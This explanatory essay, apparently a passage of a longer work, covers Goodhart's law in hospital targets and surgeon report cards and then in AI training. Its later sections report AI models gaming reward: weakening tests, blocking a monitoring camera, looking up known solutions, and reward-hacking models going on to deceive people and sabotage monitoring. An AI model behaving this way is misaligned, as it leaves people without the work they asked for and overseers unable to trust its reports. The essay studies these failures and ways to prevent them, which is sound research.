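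In the extremal case, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails outside it. Taller people generally make better basketball players, but some of the tallest people who ever lived had a growth disorder that made it hard to walk. A coach who had only seen players of ordinary height would have had no reason to expect this.

Causal failures happen when someone acts on the measure instead of only using it to select. A teacher who changes her pupils' marks raises the marks without teaching the pupils anything. Honest people can make the same kind of mistake. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a planner chooses a site for its wind speed and then builds so many windmills that they slow the wind.

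In adversarial failures, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own aims. British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it, leaving the country with more snakes. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as doubtful, but a similar problem with Soviet factory managers is better documented. Planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so managers had a reason not to exceed a target by much, even when they easily could. Bevan and Hood quote an old remark that a wise director fulfils 105% of the plan but never 125%.

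Only adversarial failures require a second person. An officer who keeps her records to herself and rewards nobody can still be misled by noise, extremes, or her own effect on what she measures.

### How much of a high score is real

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Let G be an option's true value, N the error in measuring it, and M the resulting score, so that

M = G + N

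Suppose that G and N are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An option scores 4. Its value and its error must add up to 4, and since the two have the same distribution, neither is likelier than the other to have supplied the larger part. On average, each supplies half:

E(G | M = 4) = E(N | M = 4) = 4 ÷ 2 = 2

An option that scores 4 is therefore worth 2 on average. This overestimate causes the optimizer's curse, which Manheim and Garrabrant say no inexact measure can avoid. The damage is limited, however. An option that scores 8 is worth 4 on average, so a higher score still indicates a better option on average, and an agent can correct for the noise by shrinkage, which here means halving every score.

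Heavy-tailed errors do much more damage than normally distributed ones. A quantity is heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are far more common than a normal distribution would allow. Wealth is heavy-tailed but height isn't, because someone can be a thousand times richer than the average person but not three times as tall. When errors are normally distributed, an error of 8 is so improbable that a score of 8 nearly always comes from a very good option combined with a fairly large error. When errors are heavy-tailed, one huge error may be the more likely explanation.

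To see the difference, suppose that one measurement in a thousand goes badly wrong, with errors that are typically ten times as large as usual. These numbers are invented:

| Score | Average true value with normal errors | Average true value with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.99 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.08 |

Almost every score of 4 comes from an ordinary measurement, but only about half of the scores of 6 do, and hardly any of the scores of 8. An agent that prefers an option scoring 8 to one scoring 4 gives up nearly all the value it could have had.

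If a measure's errors follow a power law (a distribution in which very large values become rare only slowly) and the true values are normally distributed, the average true value falls toward that of a randomly picked option as scores rise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values have, scores and true values are negatively correlated among the top scores. How far a very high score can be trusted therefore depends on whether the errors or the true values are more prone to extremes. If a few charities do a thousand times as much good as the rest, and evaluators' errors are modest, a very high score probably reflects mostly real good.

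### Valued things that the measure omits

A measure can capture part of the goal perfectly and leave out the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several features of the world and always wants more of each. The features compete for limited resources, so she can't maximize them all at once. She gives a machine a measure that includes only some of the features, and the machine keeps increasing that measure.

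Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and the total value is A + B + C + D. To represent users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that A² + B² + C² + D² be no more than 100. The designer finds diversity and well-being hard to measure, so the machine maximizes A + B. Suppose the site begins with little revenue or engagement and plenty of the other two:

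| A and B, each | C and D, each | Measure (A + B) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the machine does what the designer hoped. Revenue and engagement are low, so raising them reduces diversity and well-being only slightly, and the total climbs from 16 to 20. After that, each further gain reduces diversity and well-being by more than it adds, so the total falls. The last step adds 0.14 to the measure and lowers the total by 1.86. A designer who watched only the measure would see steady improvement throughout.

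Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a machine that keeps pushing a measure toward its highest possible value will eventually bring total value below where it started, however it goes about its work, if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than any given standard. This tends to be true when each extra unit of a feature adds less value than the last, or requires giving up more of the other features. Second, at least one feature that the measure omits must be able to fall far enough. If that feature can fall without limit, so can total value.

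Omitting something from a measure is not enough to make pursuing that measure harmful. If each unit of revenue gained always reduced diversity by one unit, and the two were worth the same, the machine could keep trading diversity for revenue forever without making the overall outcome worse. In the table, the loss is small because diversity can't fall below zero.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled workers whose tasks compete for their effort but whose pay depends on only some of those tasks. If a school pays its teachers for exam results, for example, a teacher who spends an hour on exam practice can't spend it getting pupils to enjoy reading. The school could add rough measures of everything else, such as an inspector's impression of how curious the pupils are, but then teachers will work on impressing the inspector. Bevan and Hood summarize the result as showing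 that neither a few good measures nor a larger number of poor ones will prevent serious distortion.

A teacher may care about reading even if nobody pays her to, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine has nothing to do without a measure. So the school can pay her a flat salary, and if she is conscientious, it may get a better mix of teaching than any bonus would produce.

### Heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania

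In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates that November. Death rates among bypass patients fell, and several studies credited these "report cards" with dramatic improvements in care.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, investigated whether surgeons were turning away the sickest patients. The states could adjust death rates only for what was in their records, and a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more than that. He can therefore lower his own rate by refusing patients, even if more people die as a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he sees 90 fairly healthy patients and 10 very sick ones. If he operates, 1% of the healthier patients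 and 10% of the sick ones will die. If he refuses the sick patients, 20% of them will die. By operating on everyone, he can expect 1.9 deaths and a death rate of 1.9%. If he refuses the sick patients, his rate falls to 1%, but the expected number of deaths among all 100 patients rises to 2.9.

Dranove and colleagues studied elderly patients who had had a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery, because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. They used records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states to remove any trend that affected the whole country equally. They judged how ill patients were mainly by what hospitals had spent on them in the year before treatment.

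By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to bypass patients elsewhere, but heart attack patients did not. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and all the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital the year before. Among those who had been, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%. Deaths in this sicker group also rose in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

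The report cards also did some good. Teaching hospitals, which are probably better at difficult cases, treated more of the sickest patients, and healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards made patients worse off overall, at least at first. Their data cover at most the first four years, so hospitals may have improved later. Their comparison also assumes that nothing else changed heart care in these two states at the same time. When they looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, they found, like earlier researchers, that the death rate fell by about one percentage point, but they think this was because the patients having surgery were healthier.

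### Waiting times in England

From 2001 the British government rated each health service organization in England from zero to three stars, based on about fifty kinds of target. Managers whose organizations did badly risked public embarrassment and losing their jobs. An ambulance service could lose all its stars by falling far short of a single key target, according to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*.

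Bevan and Hood compare England with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings. In March 2003 English hospitals reported that almost no patients had been waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in English emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

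Some of this improvement was not real. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had altered slower times to bring them under the limit. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

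In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Some patients may have misjudged the time, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Bevan and Hood concluded that the reported improvements were dramatic but that nobody knew how many were real. A minister who sees that a hospital has met its target can't tell whether care is good throughout, whether it has got worse where nobody measures it, or whether somebody has altered the figures.

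Later research on the four-hour target was more encouraging. From 2004, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours (later 95%), according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the pile-up of patients around the four-hour mark to estimate what would have happened without the target. The target shortened affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. It also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them, which suggests that the time limit influenced some decisions more than the patient's condition did. Even so, Gruber and colleagues found that mortality fell by 14%.

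*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, reports that the share of affected patients who died within a year of their visit fell from 9% to 8.7%. That is a relative fall of only about 3%, so the 14% presumably refers to a shorter period. Even a fall of that size implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost per year of healthy life that the health service routinely accepts for new treatments. Extra admissions could explain the fall in deaths, but in the working-paper version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) found suggestive evidence that shorter waits were the cause.

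Another study, of English hospitals from 2002 to 2007, found no harmful side effects of the target. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments* disputes how much this proves, because hospitals cheat in different ways and the effects may not show up in national totals. But a target can save lives even if hospitals falsify some of the figures. The English target probably did good because long waits are dangerous, so much of what hospitals did to improve the figure also helped patients. By contrast, a surgeon could improve his figure by refusing a patient who needed him.

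### Which remedy for which failure

Taking several measurements reduces ordinary noise. In the model with normal errors, an option that averages 4 on two independent measurements is worth 2.67, and one that averages 4 on ten is worth 3.64. If all ten share the same error, they are no more informative than one. Using several measures can also cover more of what people value, but only if somebody thinks to include what was missing. The star ratings drew on about fifty kinds of target, and the eye hospital still found something that none of them protected.

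Unannounced audits work against deliberate cheating. English hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits, which they could do only because they knew the dates. In 2002, auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital organizations and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. But Bevan and Hood found no systematic auditing, and suspected that officials preferred not to look for problems that would spoil their own success. Auditing the records would not have exposed the surgeons, because a surgeon who refuses sick patients can still report his death rate accurately.

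To expose that, somebody has to check the goal more directly, as Dranove and colleagues did by including heart attack patients who never had surgery. Such checks can reveal a failure whatever its cause, even if nobody intended it. But they are expensive and slow. Dranove and colleagues published their results more than twelve years after the first report card. Governments could check smaller, random samples of patients more often, though they would be wise not to base anyone's pay on the results. Readmissions and deaths are closer to the goal than a surgeon's record is, but hospitals could learn to manipulate those measures too.

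Optimizing a measure less aggressively helps when the measure fails at extreme values or omits part of the goal. The website would have done best to stop when all four features stood at 5. Holding back has no benefit when the only problem is ordinary noise, and an agent that settles for a score of 2 when it could have had 4 gives up one unit of value on average. If the errors might have heavy tails, an extremely high score is a reason to check the measurement before acting on it.

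*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines AI systems trained to raise an imperfect score, with a penalty for departing from their original behaviour. If the score's errors have light tails, developers can get as much true value as they like by relaxing the penalty. If the tails are heavy, a system can reach an arbitrarily high score despite the penalty and be no more useful than before training.

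Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other kinds of restraint. The machine could leave every omitted feature unchanged, so that any gain in the measure would be real, but this is difficult when the omitted features are numerous and partly unknown. Or the designer could keep revising the measure. She would start by rewarding revenue and engagement, then switch to rewarding diversity and well-being if those fell behind. This works only if the machine changes things slowly enough for her to respond, doesn't waste resources, and leaves her free to change the measure. She also has to be able to judge diversity and well-being, which she found hard in the first place.

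Some critics would give up tight targets. Hospitals in New Zealand also gamed an emergency department target, and Hamblin and Shuker (2020) argue in *Beyond Targets* that such targets reflect distrust of professionals and may deepen it. They would rather have patients, local hospitals and central agencies agree on local ways to pursue national goals. Bevan and Hood warn that the alternatives to targets also have well-known problems, and abolishing the four-hour target would probably have led to more deaths.

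The case for dropping the surgeons' report cards is stronger, because a state could stop publishing death rates but still send each surgeon their own. Surgeons could still learn from their results and would have much less reason to refuse sick patients. But patients could no longer use the rates to choose a hospital, and the sickest patients probably gain the most from choosing well.

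## Artificial agents trained and guided by outcomes

In reinforcement learning, developers let an artificial agent attempt a task, score each attempt with a number called the reward, and adjust the agent so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Much of the agent's skill may come from this score, whereas a surgeon knows how to operate, and probably wants his patients to live, before anyone publishes their death rate.

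Outcomes can shape an agent's behavior through training or through planning. Suppose a delivery robot has earned high rewards by turning left at the bakery. It is now more likely to turn left there, and it can do so without predicting anything. A robot that plans uses a map to predict how long each route will take and picks the quickest. If roadworks close the left turn, the planner can change its route as soon as someone corrects the map, whereas the trained robot will keep trying to turn left until enough low rewards have weakened the habit. But as a commenter on the online post *Where do you get your capabilities from?* points out, an agent's model of the world can be wrong, and a planner with a wrong map may pick a slow route.

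The post calls both processes consequentialism, along with evolution, whereas Arbital reserves the word for agents that forecast. One agent can combine both processes. If a program scores better when it plans, training will strengthen its planning.

### How training assigns credit

A basic training method, the policy gradient, compares the reward for each attempt with the usual reward. If the attempt did better than usual, the method makes every action in it slightly more likely. If it did worse, the method makes them all slightly less likely. For an attempt with *n* actions, the update is

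Δθ = α(R − b) × [∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇log π(aₙ|sₙ)]

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the agent, α is a small step size, R is the reward for the attempt and b is the usual reward. π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability the agent gave action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely.

Suppose the robot faces a single junction and turns left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When θ is 0, this probability is 50%, and the gradient for turning left is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The robot turns left and receives a reward of 1, compared with the usual 0.5. If α is 1, θ rises by (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of turning left rises to 56%. If the robot had received no reward, the probability would have fallen to 44%.

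In a longer attempt, R − b is the same for every action, so a robot that succeeds after two hundred steps despite a blunder at step thirty will become more likely to repeat the blunder. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

Repetition helps to identify blunders, because a blunder will turn up more often in failures than in successes. If a step raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, about 50 attempts with it and 50 without will usually reveal the difference. If it raises the chance only from 49% to 51%, it takes about 5,000 of each. A program that practises on a computer can make that many attempts, unlike a person making decisions about a marriage, but each attempt at a long task takes a lot of time and computation.

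### Whether the agent pursues the reward

The formula does not require the agent to know that rewards exist. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that reward shapes an agent without becoming what the agent values. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens the internal processes that led it to recognize the trash, go toward it and put it away. The post predicts that agents trained this way will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake.

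Agents trained to achieve an outcome may instead pursue something else that accompanied high reward in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent. Developers rewarded it for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead.

But an agent can also learn to work out what its grader rewards, since this helps with almost any task. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because an agent that aims to satisfy its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

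To separate them, the researchers trained copies of a model on made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to break an explicit promise in order to finish. The researchers used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its training:

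| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use. Neither version had gone through safety training, so the results may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. They also don't refute the Alignment Forum post, because the test can't be used to distinguish an agent that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose. Either kind could stop behaving well when it expected no grader.

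### Scoring the answer or the steps

Developers can improve credit assignment by scoring each step (process supervision) as well as, or instead of, the final result (outcome supervision). In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on school arithmetic problems. They trained one model on whether its final answers were right and another to imitate worked solutions written by people. Each model then made 96 attempts at every problem, and a separate scoring model helped choose among them.

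| Model trained on | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The models got the right answer almost equally often, but the one trained on final answers was nearly three times as likely to reach it by faulty reasoning. This is to be expected, because training on final answers fully rewards a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. The exact figures are uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 22.8% if one was enough.

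*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder mathematics and far more human labour. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers used the labels to train a reward model to predict the probability that each step was correct. The score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities, so ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, this method scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% when the reward model was trained on final answers. The results show that labelling steps produces a better reward model, but the study did not test how much the model that wrote the solutions would improve if it were trained on these scores.

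Labelling the steps of a solution is expensive. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cheaper method that rewards a model only for correctly predicting whether a solution's outcome is right. To predict well, the model often has to find the faulty step, so it also gets better at checking steps. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues had found that their reward models trained on final answers agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the labels used to train them.

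A learned judge of steps is still an imperfect measure, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can exploit the judge's quirks without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with automatic checks where a step has a precise specification. Many steps, unlike a line of algebra, have no such specification. For example, nobody can say whether an agent was right to email a supplier today without some idea of what the email will lead to.

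### Judging each step by its promise

Scoring each step also doesn't prevent an agent from using one step to make a later reward easier to get. For example, an accounting program might pick an auditor and then receive a reward based on the audit. A supervisor gives it 3 points for picking a strict auditor or 1 for a lenient one, and the audit then earns it 5 points if the auditor is strict or 10 if the auditor is lenient. Ordinary training credits the choice with the later reward as well, so picking the lenient auditor is worth 11 points and picking the strict one is worth 8.

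Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which credits each step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later. The accounting program would then get 3 for choosing the strict auditor and 1 for the lenient one, so it would learn to choose the strict one. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones that look promising to the overseer at each step.

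Farquhar and colleagues tested the method against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- **Code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which earned reward by passing them. With ordinary training it learned to write undemanding tests, so its rewards were high but its programs were poor. With MONA its rewards were lower and its programs better.
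- **Loans.** A model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, nationality influenced the decisions even though the summaries never mentioned it. With MONA, the model did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
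- **Boxes.** In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training it blocked the camera and collected the reward twice. With MONA it pushed in one box.

These are small tests that the researchers designed to reward cheating. In the code test, they even told the model to program badly at first, so that it would have something to learn.

Reward hacking returned when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the reward it earned served as the approval. The model being trained learned to write summaries that influenced the copy's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and never on how it turned out.

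MONA makes the agent safer by giving up some of the feedback that an aspiring consequentialist wants. An overseer would probably not have approved a move that the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user. In January 2025 its inventors did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because they thought better monitoring was enough.

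MONA also needs a good overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the published data on the box test that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs and MONA led to none. The overseer in that test had perfect foresight. When Heath replaced it with one that had to learn what to approve, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's best run had about 1,500 training steps, while the original experiment had about a million. The agent had barely learned to push a box and so had little chance to learn to cheat, which makes the absence of cheating weak evidence that learned overseers are safe.

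### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Widely used models also cheat on tests that weren't designed to encourage cheating. METR, which tests how well AI systems can work on their own, looked for cheating in its software and research tasks. According to its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, perhaps because the model could see exactly how the tasks in the second set were scored. On one task it cheated in every run.

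METR found these cases by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the records, then checking the suspicious runs by hand. When it tried both methods on an older model, each found cheating that the other missed, so the true rates may be considerably higher.

The cheating did not seem to come from a misunderstanding. After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether it fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. METR also added instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results:

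| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use this to fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs, so none of the instructions clearly helped. People who took METR's tests could earn money by scoring well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few used them.

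The problem persists in later models. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one group of METR tasks in early 2026. In June the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding test. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Both figures come from tests where cheating was unusually tempting or easy. Findings are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often, and one study that Rogero cites found that they cheat less. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging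 Face in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their work was scored.

Cheating on tests may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that had learned to reward hack were much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations, but not from more complex tasks. According to Rogero, telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed worked better. The reason is poorly understood, and later work found gaps in the protection. Still, the result suggests that what a model learns from an act depends partly on whether the act counts as breaking a rule. Kulveit made a similar guess about how small thefts change a person.

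When a monitor catches a model cheating, METR would rather have developers find and fix the flaw in the scoring than lower the model's reward. It warns that lowering the reward for detected cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. Fixing the scoring may get harder as models improve, because people will find it harder to tell a clever solution from a trick.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

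A designer can build an agent that allows for flaws in its reward, instead of looking for a perfect reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The agent should interpret that evidence in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

Suppose a designer rewards a garden robot for fast deliveries and penalizes it for crossing flower beds. She tests it in a garden without ponds. In a new garden, wading through a pond would save time worth 5 points. The reward includes no penalty for wading, so a robot that took it literally would wade in. But the reward would have worked well in the test garden whether wading was harmless or ruinous, so the missing penalty is no evidence that wading is harmless. If the robot initially assigned a 10% probability to wading causing 100 points of damage, it should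 still assign 10%. The expected damage is 10 points, more than the 5 points saved, so the robot should go around.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption behind this, that the stated reward leads to nearly the best behaviour in the environment where the designer tested it. The assumption fails for the website designer who rewarded revenue and engagement, because her reward gave bad results on her own site. An agent that trusted it there would conclude that she didn't care about the community's well-being. The robot also needs a sensible starting probability, because it won't hesitate at a pond if it has never considered that water might matter.

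An assistance game lets an agent keep learning what a person wants while it works. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a version in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the reward depends on and the person a reason to teach it.

For example, a travel program estimates a 60% chance that Maya wants the cheapest train and a 40% chance that she wants the fastest. The right ticket is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. Buying the cheapest ticket has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking her first guarantees the right ticket but subtracts 1 for lost time, for a total of 9, so the program asks. It would stop asking once its estimate for either train rose above 95%. That is convenient for Maya if the estimate is accurate, but a program with a mistaken model of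 her preferences would pass 95% too soon and stop asking when she most needed it to.

The program is at serious risk of misreading Maya because it has to know how her behaviour depends on her wishes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that her best strategy also depends on what the program currently believes. If she buys a cheap ticket herself, she may want cheap tickets, or she may be trying to correct a program that keeps buying expensive ones.

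Inferring what people want is harder when there are several of them, because one person may gain by misleading the system. Suppose one flatmate wants the heating at 22 degrees, another wants 18, and the thermostat is set to the average of what they seem to want. The first can get 22 by pretending to want 26. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) examines such incentives to mislead, and how far they weaken when people have to show their preferences through choices that require some sacrifice. For example, the first flatmate might be more honest if he had to spend an evening at 26 degrees before the thermostat was set.

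Assistance games are also computationally hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies mostly used tiny worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer, while its own world has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient methods that get within a fixed fraction of the best possible result, but an assistant that uses them can still misread people.

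### Optimizing less

A quantilizer is an agent designed for rewards that may be inaccurate. It takes a set of plans that people already trust, such as those competent staff would suggest, and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction *q*. Suppose one of 1,000 such plans is a disaster that happens to get the highest score. An agent that maximizes the score will choose it, while a quantilizer with *q* set at 10% picks at random from the top hundred and has a 1% chance of choosing it.

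*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a quantilizer so that it can never make a plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted set. Here the chance of disaster rises from one in a thousand to ten in a thousand. This limit gives less protection when decisions repeat. After a hundred independent decisions of this kind, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, compared with about 10% when picking from the trusted plans at random.

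*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted set would come from. Plans by competent staff could serve for ordinary work, but nobody has such a set for problems that people have never solved. The method also gives up good plans along with bad ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects that optimizing less strongly in general would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to MONA, which limits how far ahead an agent is trained to optimize.

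### Should a machine choose by consequences?

All these designs still involve some search for high-scoring results. A developer could instead try to build a machine that follows rules or acts from something like good character, without working out each time which action would have the best consequences.

The argument for keeping the search is that it finds things nobody knows yet. *Where do you get your capabilities from?* argues that all ability ultimately comes from somebody or something trying options and keeping what works. Language models take a shortcut by imitating human writing, but people had to acquire the abilities first. According to the post, imitation should match the best people, and perhaps do a little better, but not go far beyond them. If that is right, a machine that only copies approved conduct is unlikely to find a cure that no doctor has found.

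Human approval has a similar limit. When people rated ChatGPT's answers, they judged whether an answer looked harmful, without anyone following the advice to see what happened. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, a model judges its own answers against written principles and then learns from those judgments. Both methods can teach a model what people already recognize as harmful, but neither will reveal harm caused by advice that everyone approves of.

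Rules can protect people even when an agent's target is wrong. If the target omits something important, better planning makes the agent better at sacrificing it, but a rule against deceiving people still applies. Yudkowsky argues that humans need firm rules because of biases we inherited from our ancestors. Machines did not inherit these biases, but they have been trained with rewards, and the late version of o3 usually broke its promise when it expected a grader to approve. If training has favoured excuses for breaking promises, an agent's conclusion that a particular promise doesn't matter is poor evidence that it doesn't.

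How a developer builds in a rule against lying affects when a program will lie. Suppose a planning program loses 10 points for each lie, and one lie would let it finish a project worth 15. It will lie, for a net gain of 5. A penalty of 20 would prevent that lie, but if the penalty covers everyone's lies, the program will lie once to stop two other programs from lying. The developer could count only the program's own lies, but the program might then lie today to avoid having to lie twice tomorrow.

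She could instead have the program discard any plan that begins with a lie and choose the best of those that remain. This makes the rule firm, but the filter is another measure that the program optimizes against. The best plan that passes the filter may use a true statement that misleads the listener just as badly.

An agent with an honest character would have no reason to look for loopholes, because it doesn't want to mislead anyone. But it is hard to know whether training has produced such an agent, since one that cares about honesty and one that is honest because graders reward it will give the same answers in training. Højmark and colleagues worry that training against bad behaviour may only teach a model what graders want in particular settings. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with a real character might also reward hack for its own reasons, even if training gave it no incentive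 to. Anthropic's results suggest that bad habits can spread from coding tests to other behaviour. Good habits might spread too, but those results don't show it.

Developers can also judge a machine's conduct by its consequences without having the machine judge its own conduct that way. They might train an assistant never to deceive its users because they expect this to have the best results, then change the training if the results are bad. This approach uses Ord's distinction between roles. The developers have to find out what the assistant's conduct leads to, and because they make money from the assistant, they have a reason to judge the results favorably.
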